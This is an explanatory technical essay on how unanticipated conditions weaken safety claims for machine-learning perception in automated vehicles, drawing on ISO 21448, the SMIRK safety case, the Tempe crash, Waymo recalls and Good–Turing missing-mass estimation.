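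They also tried the method on a small ground robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. Training on deliberately disturbed images, which usually makes a classifier more robust, cut the mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. The assessment showed that this retraining could reduce overall reliability, even though the retrained model might have looked better if only robustness had been measured.

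The method depends on seven explicit assumptions. The most important for the shuttle is that the recorded data represent real use. Dong and colleagues admit this may be false, because developers often balance their training data across categories. For images, the method also treats uncertainty in the estimated profile as negligible. A cell around a picture of a woman in a red coat contains slightly brighter or noisier versions of that picture. A picture of the same woman under an umbrella differs in thousands of pixels, so it is in another cell, probably an empty one.

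### SMIRK, a safety case from 2022

The safety case that Borg and colleagues published for SMIRK shows how an average can hide poor performance under a particular condition. In SMIRK, a radar detects an object on a collision course and a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An anomaly detector then rejects out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the training data. It compresses and reconstructs the part of the image around the object, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unfamiliar.

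All the images came from the simulator. Eight human figures each appeared in 616 scenarios, crossing the road or walking along it at 1 to 4 metres per second. Simple shapes such as cones and cubes appeared in another 100. To keep the final test independent, Borg and colleagues put different figures in different data sets. They trained the network on three adults and kept a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker for verification by engineers from another company.

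Borg and colleagues based the mix of pedestrian figures in the SMIRK data on pedestrians killed in Sweden rather than on an operational profile, with somewhat more women for fairness. Men account for 39% of the Swedish population, 57% of pedestrian deaths and 50% of the SMIRK data. This mix gives weight to people at greater risk, but an error rate measured on it does not estimate the rate in ordinary traffic.

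The verification set had 208,884 images. The main results were:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The network alone produced too many false positives. The anomaly detector corrected this, but it also rejected real people, which raised misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Both averages were then within their limits, so Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met its requirements.

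The published breakdown implies that the full system missed the road worker in roughly 8.5% of images within 50 metres, which is above the 7% limit. The businesswoman and the child together account for at most 336 of the 2,927 misses at that range, so at least 2,591 involve the road worker, and each figure appeared in about 30,700 images. Borg and colleagues looked most closely at the child, whom the system missed in only 0.81% of its close-range images. SMIRK was also required to recognise pedestrians irrespective of appearance.

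In operation, once the anomaly detector rejects an object, that object stays rejected, whatever later images show. A single wrong rejection can therefore cause SMIRK to miss the worker for a whole encounter.

The images are also not all independent, because they came from 1,848 pedestrian scenarios, with more than 100 images per scenario. Even if the scenarios were independent and SMIRK had missed nobody, 1,848 successes would support only the claim that the miss rate is at most about 0.16%, which is sixteen times the shuttle's limit. The verification set contains only three people, so it provides even less independent evidence if errors depend mainly on a person's appearance.

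Borg and colleagues then tested the complete system in the 25 pairwise scenarios. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity every time, yet the car hit the pedestrian twice. In one case, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which had barely slowed when it hit her. Both tests counted as passes because the requirement was only to start braking. Twenty-five passes support the claim that the failure rate is no more than about 11%, although the team also repeated the scenarios successfully with small random changes.

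Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated scenes hardly varied, apart from moving clouds. The scenes contained only what someone had scripted, so the network was shown very few objects other than pedestrians. Every pedestrian also had the same radar signature.

### Later safety cases

When Borg and colleagues wrote, ISO 21448 was still a draft and ISO had not yet published a standard for AI in road vehicles. It did so in 2024, with ISO/PAS 8800. This standard recommends deriving safety requirements partly from a definition of the system's input space and from weaknesses found in operation, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), which applies the standard to one automotive function as a proof of concept.

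Even with more guidance, the evidence is hard to produce. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes producing and validating evidence for the York method as "complex and resource-intensive", with few tools to automate it. Some recent work therefore still uses small examples. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) returns to a pedestrian detector and a braking controller in a simulator, where researchers can systematically vary the pedestrian, the distance and the weather. The German research project safe.trAIn had the larger aim of making a safety case for a driverless regional train in an open environment. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) illustrates its approach with a single component that finds the track in camera images, and concentrates on wrong labels, synthetic data and lack of robustness.

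*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes how missed detections can cause a car to crash into a stationary vehicle. The tracking software loses the vehicle after misses in nine consecutive frames, and five more misses lead to a collision. Because failures in successive frames usually share a cause, such as glare or an unfamiliar vehicle shape, a test needs to cover many different causes of failure as well as many frames.

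## Kinds of unanticipated condition

Unknown unknowns are conditions that nobody has thought of. A developer can plan tests for glare or an unfamiliar vehicle shape once somebody has thought of them, but cannot plan tests for unknown unknowns, and a trial service includes them only by luck. Using the term for any unpleasant surprise, including hazards that a company had listed or had known about and not fixed, obscures what the developer needs. A developer who lacks data on a known condition needs different help from one who has not thought of the condition.

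### What counts as an unknown unknown

An unknown unknown is a condition that affects safety and that nobody had identified when the developer made the safety claim. A new umbrella pattern that the classifier handles as well as any other is not an unknown unknown, because it does not affect safety. A safety-relevant condition that the developer discovers in the second month of service was an unknown unknown for the claim made at launch, but is not one for the next version of the claim.

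"Nobody" here means none of the people who made and checked the safety claim. Suppose that on summer evenings the park's sprinklers spray water across one of the shuttle's paths, and the classifier often misses people behind the spray. The gardeners know about the spray, but the developer ran its trial in winter and has never heard of it. The spray is still an unknown unknown for the people who made and checked the claim, although the developer could have found out about it by asking the gardeners.

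Three other situations are easy to confuse with this one:

| Situation | Example for the shuttle | What the developer lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown unknown | Sprinkler spray | The idea that the condition exists or matters |
| Known unknown | Fog, which is on the developer's list but which nobody has tested | The miss rate in fog, or how often fog occurs |
| Rare but listed condition | Moderate snow at night, which the developer has tested and expects twice a year | Frequent experience of it |
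| Known hazard left unfixed | People whom a planter half hides, and whom the classifier often misses | A remedy, or the decision to apply one |

An unanticipated condition is not necessarily rare. The sprinklers may run every evening from June to September, whereas snow at night is rare but well understood.

Whether a condition counts as identified also depends on how specifically someone has to describe it. "Something may hide a person from the camera" covers the sprinklers, but would not have led anyone to test them. Nobody, however, foresees an accident in full detail, down to the person's coat and the angle of their head. A workable rule is that people have identified a condition if their description was specific enough to test or design for. "Pedestrians sometimes cross between junctions" meets this standard, but "pedestrians may behave unusually" is too vague. Without such a rule, a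 developer can describe any accident in enough detail to make it unforeseeable, and a critic can describe it broadly enough to make it foreseeable.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards without a malfunction, appeared in July 2022. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. As Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, explain, it sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. For the shuttle, the four areas might contain these examples:

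| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A person crossing an open path on a dry afternoon | People whom a planter half hides |
| **Unknown** | The new umbrella pattern | The sprinkler spray |

The standard's goal is to make the unknown and hazardous area as small as possible. Discovering the spray moves it into the known row. The developer can then retrain the classifier, add a sensor or keep the shuttle off that path.

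Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the system, so a change to the software can make a known, harmless scenario hazardous. For example, a retrained classifier might start to miss people on dry afternoons, and at first nobody would know.

The grid has no obvious place for a known unknown such as fog. The developer knows that fog occurs but cannot yet choose a column for it. Being in the "known" row does not mean that fog is under control.

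*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) sets out the standard's model of how such hazards arise. It starts with an insufficiency, which may be in the specification or the performance. An object detector has an insufficient specification if its designers chose too short a range for the ODD, and insufficient performance if it misses too many obstacles within its range. A triggering condition activates the insufficiency and the detector makes an error, which contributes to hazardous behaviour such as a failure to brake. Harm follows only if something is in the vehicle's path and nobody avoids the collision in time.

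The triggering condition for a missed object is the combination of the object and whatever else contributed to the miss, such as bad weather or an odd appearance. A developer can therefore know every factor and still not know the triggering condition. Other conditions affect only the harm. For example, a slippery road doesn't change the camera image but makes a late stop more dangerous. An unforeseen patch of algae on the path could thus affect the safety of the whole shuttle without affecting the claim about its classifier.

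The standard covers the two hazardous areas in separate clauses. Developers test the known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and then evaluate the remaining risk. According to Birkemeyer and colleagues, the standard includes 16 suggested methods for that evaluation but no way to measure the size of the hazardous areas. Their review of 159 articles on generating test scenarios found that most approaches derive scenarios from recorded data, and that existing techniques do not meet the standard's requirements. Recordings are valuable for finding unanticipated conditions because they can contain ones that no expert would have proposed. However, a condition must occur during recording to be captured, and someone must then recognise that it matters.

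### Salay and Czarnecki's definition for training data

Salay and Czarnecki define the same terms for examples in a data set instead of operating conditions. They call a missing example a known unknown if it is similar enough to the known examples for a program to derive its label automatically, and an unknown unknown otherwise.

Suppose the shuttle's data set contains a picture of a man on a dry path. The same picture with artificial snow added is a known unknown, because the label "pedestrian" still applies. A picture of someone in an inflatable dinosaur costume is probably an unknown unknown, because no simple alteration of the existing pictures would produce it with a reliable label.

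The two definitions can disagree. If the developer has listed carnival costumes as a concern, the condition is known, but most of the missing pictures are still unknown unknowns in Salay and Czarnecki's sense. The opposite case is more worrying. Salay and Czarnecki would call a slightly darker copy of a training picture a known unknown because its correct label is obvious, but the developer still does not know whether the classifier will produce that label. If the classifier misses people at exactly that brightness and nobody suspects it, the safety claim has an unknown unknown.

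Salay and Czarnecki recommend altering existing examples to cover the known unknowns, but they are less sure how to cover the rest. Because the space of possibilities is very large, they suggest concentrating on the boundary of the category, for example by using a second neural network to generate images that fool the classifier. Another proposal is to run two different autopilots in one vehicle and record the situations in which they disagree. This finds difficult scenes without anyone having to imagine them, but it misses those in which both autopilots make the same mistake.

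They also describe a "coverage argument", which would show that the cases relevant to safety are very likely to be known or known unknowns. Errors on everything else could then be ignored. This argument requires a claim about the probability of things that are absent from the data. For the shuttle, the developer would have to argue that dinosaur costumes, and everything else the data cannot be extended to cover, are together too rare to affect the limit of one miss in 10,000.

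### Three places where the condition can lie

How an unanticipated condition affects the safety claim depends on where it lies relative to the ODD. Let $s$ be a real scene and $\varphi(s)$ its description in the ODD's terms, such as rainfall, light, road surface and types of road user. The ODD is a set $D$ of permitted descriptions, and the scene is inside it if $\varphi(s) \in D$.

Some conditions are **outside the vocabulary**, meaning that no attribute describes them. Sprinkler spray, for example, is neither rain nor one of the particulates in PAS 1883. A restrictive definition would exclude the spray, as it would the fog that the Capri text omits, and a permissive one would include both. The Capri text states neither rule, so it is unclear whether the claim applies in these conditions. After an accident, the developer and the injured person could each cite the text in their favour.

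**Some unanticipated conditions lie inside the domain.** Every attribute has a permitted value, but nobody considered that combination of values, or a value that extreme. The shuttle's domain permits snowfall, night and cyclists. If a bicycle lamp lights up the falling snow and the glare hides the rider, the scene is inside the domain even though nobody anticipated it. A crowd of four people per square metre is also inside the domain, because the domain sets no limit on density.

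**Inside the domain, in a feature that people do not notice.** Suppose the shuttle's classifier has come to use the dark joints between paving slabs to locate people's feet, and the park refills the joints with paler mortar. The surface is still "segmented" and visitors see the same path, but the classifier misses more people. If $s$ is a scene before the work, $s'$ the same scene after it, and $r$ the miss rate,

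$$\varphi(s) = \varphi(s') \quad\text{but}\quad r(s') \gg r(s)$$

The description omits both the sprinklers and the mortar, so the formula alone does not distinguish the spray from the mortar joints. They differ in practice because once somebody points out the spray, everyone can see that it is a condition, and an operator can stop the shuttle until the sprinklers are off, whereas nobody standing on the repaired path would see any reason to stop. Some cases are borderline, since a photographer may easily see a detail that someone else could not notice.

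The claim covers both the bicycle lamp in the snow and the pale mortar. A claim that the classifier meets its limit throughout the domain is false in those conditions, even though nobody had thought of them. A claim about the average miss rate may still be true, depending on how often the conditions occur. Suppose the classifier misses everyone in the unforeseen condition but only one person in 20,000 elsewhere, which is half the permitted rate. The average claim becomes false once that condition accounts for more than about one encounter in 20,000, or one every 40 days.

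The result may be the opposite for the spray. Under a restrictive definition, the claim doesn't cover people behind the spray, so it stays true even when the classifier misses them. But restricting the definition doesn't make anyone on the path safer.

### Tempe, March 2018

Real accidents are harder to classify than invented ones. The crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle, looks at first like a good example of an unforeseen condition. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, investigated it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a record of how the system, which belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, classified her:

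| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary and along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
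| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The crash happened within the limits Uber had set for its tests. Those limits confined the system to mapped routes and speeds up to 45 mph, and ruled out heavy rain and snow, but allowed testing in any light. The night was dry and the street had working lamps.

In the terms used above, pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk were a known hazard for Uber, not an unknown unknown. Its vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators reported meeting such pedestrians occasionally, and its training prepared them for it. Yet the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing there, and Uber left the hazard to the operator. The NTSB called such crossings an anticipated risk that the company had not managed adequately.

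The answer is less certain if the condition is described more narrowly. The danger arose because the software kept changing its classification of a person with a bicycle and discarded the object's previous positions at every change. Each part was familiar to somebody, but the combination may well have surprised the software's designers. If so, it was an unforeseen combination inside the domain.

The classifier did fail, since it never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB gives two explanations that do not quite agree. One passage attributes the failure to her being away from a crosswalk, because the design did not account for jaywalkers. Another states that the system could identify pedestrians but did not allow for them crossing there. The first explanation places the fault in the specification, but under the second the classifier may simply have performed badly on a person with a bicycle.

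The car might have avoided killing her even with the wrong label. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and a system that stored her earlier positions could have detected that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. When the software did recognise an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid reacting to false alarms. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment among the contributing factors.

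Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber made changes that did not require a more accurate classifier. It programmed its system to allow for jaywalkers and to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it left Volvo's braking switched on.

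### San Antonio, April 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove into floodwater on a road in San Antonio, Texas. The water swept it away, and Waymo suspended its service in the city, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. The company then recalled 3,791 vehicles.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a required report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, Waymo describes the defect. A Waymo car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" on a road with a 40 mph limit and continued at reduced speed. More generally, on faster roads, Waymo's vehicles might slow for a flooded lane but not stop.

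Flooding was a known condition for both the industry and Waymo, not an unknown unknown. PAS 1883, a British document that does not bind an American company, had listed it as an attribute since 2020. Waymo's software could already detect floodwater, so somebody there had thought of it. Waymo may have given less thought to how the software would respond on a faster road, though it may have had a warning about that too. A press report quoted at length in the Off the Kuff blog post *Waymo recalls robotaxis for flood fixes* describes the incident as the second recent one in the city in which a Waymo vehicle struggled with flooding.

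According to Waymo's own brief account, the classifier worked and the response was wrong, though the word "potentially" in that account leaves some room for doubt. The system may have recognised the water but misjudged the danger, since a camera sees the surface of water but not its depth, which determines whether a car can get through.

A later incident suggests that a vehicle can also be too cautious about water. FOX 7 Austin reported that in early May a Waymo vehicle blocked a lane in Austin, apparently because of water on the road. Witnesses saw human drivers pass through the next lane without trouble. A rule to stop for all water would have kept the car in San Antonio out of the flood, but it would also cause many more blocked lanes.

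Waymo first responded by narrowing the domain. On the day of the incident, it used weather restrictions and map changes to exclude further conditions from the vehicles' "approved scope of operation". This was a sensible precaution, but it implies that those conditions had previously been in scope. The drive into the flood therefore counts against any claim that the vehicles were safe throughout the earlier scope.

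The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* (2026) reported in mid-May that Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy and more software safeguards. When it acknowledged the recall, NHTSA told the company to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's vehicles repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. Austin's school district counted 19 cases. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the vehicle was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

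In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, Waymo explained that it had designed them not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, a Waymo vehicle waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved on.

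A stopped school bus is a very well-known hazard, but Waymo's engineers had apparently not foreseen how the new predictions would interact with the older rule about not obstructing. They learned of the first event, which occurred on 22 September, through routine monitoring and identified its cause in October. Until then, the interaction was an unknown unknown to them. It resembles an unforeseen combination inside the domain, except that half of the combination was in the software. No ODD could have listed it, because an ODD describes the world outside the vehicle.

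In ISO 21448's grid, the August release would have moved a known scenario from the harmless column to the hazardous one. Tests of the July software would not have revealed this, even if they had included hundreds of school buses. So a safety claim has to specify the software version as well as the conditions, and a new version needs its own evidence.

According to Waymo, the vehicles recognised the buses well enough to slow or stop for them, so the classifier was again not at fault. The errors came later, in predicting what others would do and deciding how to respond.

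That account may be incomplete. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported six cases in Atlanta since May, about three months before the August release. If any of them happened before the release, it had a different cause. NHTSA also thought earlier incidents were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

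Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November 2025, but the NTSB opened an investigation into further incidents in Austin, including two in January 2026. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing it.

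Waymo replies that it has improved its vehicles' behaviour considerably and has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because police do not see every violation, the first event in Waymo's chronology did not lead to a citation, and schools are closed for much of the summer.

The hazard was already known when the incidents after the fix occurred. Their cause is a known unknown. It could be the old defect, a new one or a failure to recognise some buses. Until the investigators report, it is too early to say whether the classifier failed in these incidents.

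### Failures that accident records may not reveal

In another recall, Waymo states that its vehicles might drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). PAS 1883 also lists road works as an attribute, so this too was a familiar condition.

These cases do not show that unknown unknowns are unimportant, because incidents with a familiar name are easier to notice and count. For example, a school district can review its bus cameras for vehicles that drive past, but nobody counts encounters with pale mortar.

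Accident reports also describe scenes in human terms, such as "bicycle", "flood" or "bus". The NTSB's table for Tempe records which labels the system produced, but not which features of the sensor data made them change. The cause may have been something a person can understand, such as the bicycle frame beside the woman's legs, or a pattern in the laser returns that no one would notice. To find out, engineers would have to replay the recorded data through the same software, altering one feature at a time to see when the label changed.

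## Why unanticipated conditions weaken the claim

An unanticipated condition doesn't by itself make a safety claim false. The shuttle's classifier may recognise people behind sprinkler spray perfectly well. The usual argument is that such conditions leave the claim unproven:

1. The claim covers every condition in the ODD.
2. The evidence covers only conditions that somebody named or that occurred during testing.
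3. The remaining conditions have some total probability above zero.
4. Nobody knows the classifier's miss rate in those conditions, and it may be high.
5. The evidence therefore does not establish the claim.

This argument is effective against a claim that the classifier meets its limit in every condition, but it is incomplete against a claim about the average miss rate, because a random sample of encounters also provides evidence about conditions that nobody has named.

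### The four premises

The first premise covers only conditions inside the ODD, so it doesn't apply to sprinkler spray if a restrictive definition of the ODD excludes it. If the claim is about the average miss rate, even a condition inside the ODD may hardly matter. If the condition arises in one encounter in a million and the classifier misses everyone in those encounters, the average rises by a hundredth of the shuttle's limit.

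In support of the second premise, *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2020) argues that no ODD can describe every situation a vehicle will face, since anything physically possible can happen. Even on a motorway, where typical conditions are well known, designers might overlook a cyclist who has no right to be there. But the premise confuses failing to anticipate a condition with failing to test it. A condition nobody named can still occur during a test, and the encounter counts as evidence.

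The third premise is hard to deny for a public park. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes the distribution of conditions as long-tailed and perhaps heavy-tailed, meaning that rare cases together make up a substantial share. It says that anticipating all of them is impossible, especially those that are patterns of pixels with no everyday name. But a probability above zero is a weak result, because one encounter in a billion would not matter for the shuttle, while one in a thousand might.

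The same paper qualifies the fourth premise by pointing out that not every rare case is difficult, even if it never came up in development. Let $m$ be the total probability of the unseen conditions. The overall miss rate is then

$$r = (1-m)\,r_{\text{seen}} + m\,r_{\text{unseen}}$$

Suppose the classifier misses 0.00005 of people in previously encountered conditions, half the permitted rate, and unseen conditions account for one encounter in 1,000. The claim about the average miss rate stays true as long as the classifier misses no more than about 5% of people in the unseen conditions. A developer therefore needs rough estimates of both $m$ and $r_{\text{unseen}}$, or a way to avoid estimating them separately.

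### Testing without a list of conditions

If the developer draws test encounters at random from the real service, each condition appears about as often as it does in use, whether or not anyone anticipated it. The 29,956 encounters without a miss that support the shuttle's limit therefore bound the average miss rate over all conditions.

Suppose an unnamed condition accounts for one encounter in 5,000 and the classifier misses every person in those encounters. That alone would put the miss rate at twice the limit. The chance that the condition never appears in the test is $0.9998^{29{,}956}$, or about 0.25%. Reviewers only have to notice that the classifier missed somebody, not work out what was unusual about the scene.

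Splitting the danger among many conditions does not change the result. If 2,000 unnamed conditions each arise once in 10 million encounters, their combined rate is again one in 5,000, and the chance that none of them appears is still about 0.25%. ISO 21448 uses this kind of reasoning when it calls for statistical evidence about unknown scenarios. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, the standard requires the tests as a whole to be representative of the possible scenarios.

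So the second premise does not hold for the average claim, and the conclusion follows only for the every-condition claim. Suppose one encounter in 100,000 involves a visitor in an unusual reclining wheelchair whom the classifier always misses. There is a 74% chance that the test includes no such encounter. These misses barely change the average, but the average claim gives this visitor no protection.

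### How much sampling, and of what

The shuttle can finish its test in 60 days because its limit is fairly loose. Testing against a limit of one miss in a million would take about 16 years. For cars on public roads, Koopman (2018), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, starts from one critical accident per 100 million miles in his talk *Software Risk and Autonomy*. He recommends testing for three to ten times that distance, or 300 million to a billion miles. A billion miles is about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

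The calculation also assumes that the system, its surroundings and the way people use it stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini points this out about the RAND Corporation's well-known estimate of how far self-driving cars must drive to demonstrate their safety. Jones (2025) quotes him in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. A contributor to the discussion grants that these assumptions are normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful, because if the evidence is too thin even when nothing changes, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

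Suppose a shop starts selling a mirrored raincoat after the shuttle's trial. A year later, one encounter in 1,000 involves someone wearing the coat, and the classifier misses a tenth of these people. These misses add 0.0001 to the average miss rate, which is the entire limit. The trial result was correct for the park at the time, and a longer trial would not have included the coat either. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, note that new phenomena may emerge even if the original list of triggering conditions was sufficient. ISO 21448 therefore requires developers to set up, before release, a process for monitoring vehicles in the field, and to reconsider the risk if an assumption about the environment or the traffic rules changes.

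Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that every software update, perhaps weekly, may invalidate earlier driving experience. If the shuttle's developer released a new classifier each month, no version would stay in service long enough to complete a 60-day test.

A classifier is easier to retest than a whole vehicle, because the developer can replay recorded images through the new version. The recording remains a fair sample of what the camera sees if the shuttle's route and speed stay much the same. But the developer must not have trained on it, and repeatedly choosing among versions by their results on the same recording will favour those that happen to suit it. Replay also tests the new classifier only on conditions present in the park on the day of the recording, which did not include mirrored coats.

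### The Good–Turing estimate

Even without a clean test of the current version, a developer can estimate how much of the park's traffic belongs to types not yet seen. Statisticians call this the missing mass, the total probability of all types that have not yet appeared in a sample. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s (*Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem*, 2023). Their estimator uses only the types that have appeared exactly once.

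Suppose encounters are independent and fall into types, and type $y$ has probability $p_y$. After $n$ encounters, type $y$ is still unseen with probability $(1-p_y)^n$, so the expected missing mass is

$$E[M_n] = \sum_y p_y\,(1-p_y)^n$$

Now add one encounter. Type $y$ appears exactly once in $n+1$ encounters with probability $(n+1)\,p_y\,(1-p_y)^n$, because its single appearance can come in any of $n+1$ positions. Let $K_1$ be the number of types that appear exactly once. Adding over all types and dividing by $n+1$ gives

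$$\frac{E[K_1(n+1)]}{n+1} = \sum_y p_y\,(1-p_y)^n = E[M_n]$$

The two sums are identical, a result that *Forking* (2026) also uses for sequences of text. If we set one encounter aside at random, its type is missing from the others exactly when that type appears only once in the whole sample. The share of encounters whose type appears once therefore estimates the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type. If ten encounters consist of five people walking alone, three couples, one person on crutches and one with a pram, two types appear once, and the estimate is 20%.

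In practice people divide by the size of the sample they have:

$$\hat M = \frac{K_1}{n}$$

This estimate is slightly too high on average, because it describes a sample with one fewer encounter. For 100,000 encounters, the difference is at most about 0.000004.

Suppose the shuttle's developer records 100,000 encounters over 200 days and finds 240 types that appear exactly once. The estimated missing mass is 240/100,000, or 0.24%, so the shuttle should meet a new type slightly more than once a day. If the classifier misses 10% of people in unseen types, they contribute

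$$0.0024 \times 0.10 = 0.00024$$

to the overall miss rate. That is more than twice the whole target, even if the classifier misses nobody else. To stay within the target, it could miss at most about 4% of people in new types.

The 10% is an assumption, and the developer can sometimes check it. Each of the 240 types was new when it appeared. If the current classifier had no part of these recordings in its training data, its results on the 240 encounters show how well it handles new types. Missing 24 of them would support the 10% figure. If it missed none, a rate of 10% would be practically impossible. With no misses, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for such types is about 3/240, and multiplying by the missing mass gives

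$$\frac{3}{240} \times \frac{240}{100{,}000} = \frac{3}{100{,}000}$$

The developer would get the same bound from 100,000 encounters without a miss, ignoring types. Good–Turing therefore adds nothing to a clean random test of average performance. It is more useful when the developer has already trained the classifier on the recordings, so that good results on the 240 encounters are weak evidence, or when the developer has recorded conditions but has no test results for them.

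### The estimate depends on who sorts the encounters

The number 240 depends on how somebody divided encounters into types, so the same recordings from the same park can give very different estimates of the missing mass. If the types are only "day" and "night", both appear thousands of times, so no type appears exactly once and the estimate is zero. If a type includes the exact coat, posture, position and light, every encounter is unique and the estimate is 100%.

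The assumed miss rate has to change with how finely the developer divides encounters into types. With very fine types, nearly every future encounter is new, but most of these are ordinary people who differ slightly from earlier ones, and the classifier will miss few of them. Applying the 10% figure to a missing mass of 100% would predict that the classifier misses one person in ten across the whole park. Ideally, the classifier would have about the same miss rate for everyone within a type, but a developer who could divide encounters that well would already understand the classifier's weaknesses.

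*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows how strongly the division into types matters in data from wearable motion sensors. It extends missing mass to types with too few examples by measuring the total probability of all types seen fewer than $\tau$ times. Sorting one data set by activity alone gave 14 types. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of the movement gave 78. The share of poorly supported types rose at each step, although the data had not changed.

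Pal and colleagues report that about 95% of the probability lies in types with fewer than five examples, both for finely divided sensor data and for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. They calculated this figure from observed frequencies, so it is the share of records in those types. It is not the missing mass, because types with no records contribute nothing to it. A high figure is unsurprising for the hospital data, which has only 275 admissions and many possible diagnoses. It would also be a mistake to apply the figure to driving.

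Good–Turing also cannot count a type that nobody recognises. When the park's slabs have pale new mortar, a reviewer will file each encounter under "dry slabs, daylight" with thousands of others, so the mortar is never counted as a type seen once. Spray filed under "rain" is missed in the same way. The estimate can also include conditions that the developer anticipated. If the developer listed moderate snow at night but the trial had none, that snow is still part of the missing mass.

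The assumption of independent encounters is also a problem. If the 200 days run from October to April, the estimate describes the chance of meeting a new type on another day in those months, and does not account for the sprinklers, which start in June.

### Koopman's heavy tail

Developers measure the miss rate and also fix the failures they find. Koopman argues in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a heavy tail of surprises could defeat this process of driving, failing and fixing, so developers might not be able to work through the unanticipated conditions one by one.

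His 2018 talk compares two imaginary worlds. In both, a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles and drives a billion miles in testing. The table adds the number of kinds that the test would find and the number it would find exactly once:

| | Few kinds of surprise | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
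| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds found | Almost certainly all 100 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds found exactly once | Almost certainly none | About 990 |
| Distance between surprises after fixing every kind found | Very long | 1.01 million miles |

In the first world, each kind of surprise appears about ten times, and the developer can fix them all. In the second, nearly every surprise is of a new kind, so a billion miles of testing lets the developer fix only 1,000 kinds out of 100,000, which removes about 1% of the risk.

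A heavy tail makes the risk hard to remove, but the test measures the rate of one surprise per million miles equally well whether or not the tail is heavy. The Good–Turing estimate also distinguishes the two cases. If 990 kinds of surprise are each found once in a billion miles, the estimate is 0.99 surprises of new kinds per million miles, almost the original rate.

Koopman's numbers are hypothetical, and his slide applying the heavy tail to the real world had a question mark. He is more confident in the later *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, where he writes that he expects self-driving vehicles to face such a tail. He compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots, which a sample of a million tickets would probably not include. Many of his examples combine familiar things. For instance, a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks like a road worker holding a portable one, but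 after stopping, the car should drive on in the first case and wait in the second. *Dash2Sim* (2026) describes the same pattern within a fixed ODD, where each extra hour of fleet driving adds mostly common scenarios.

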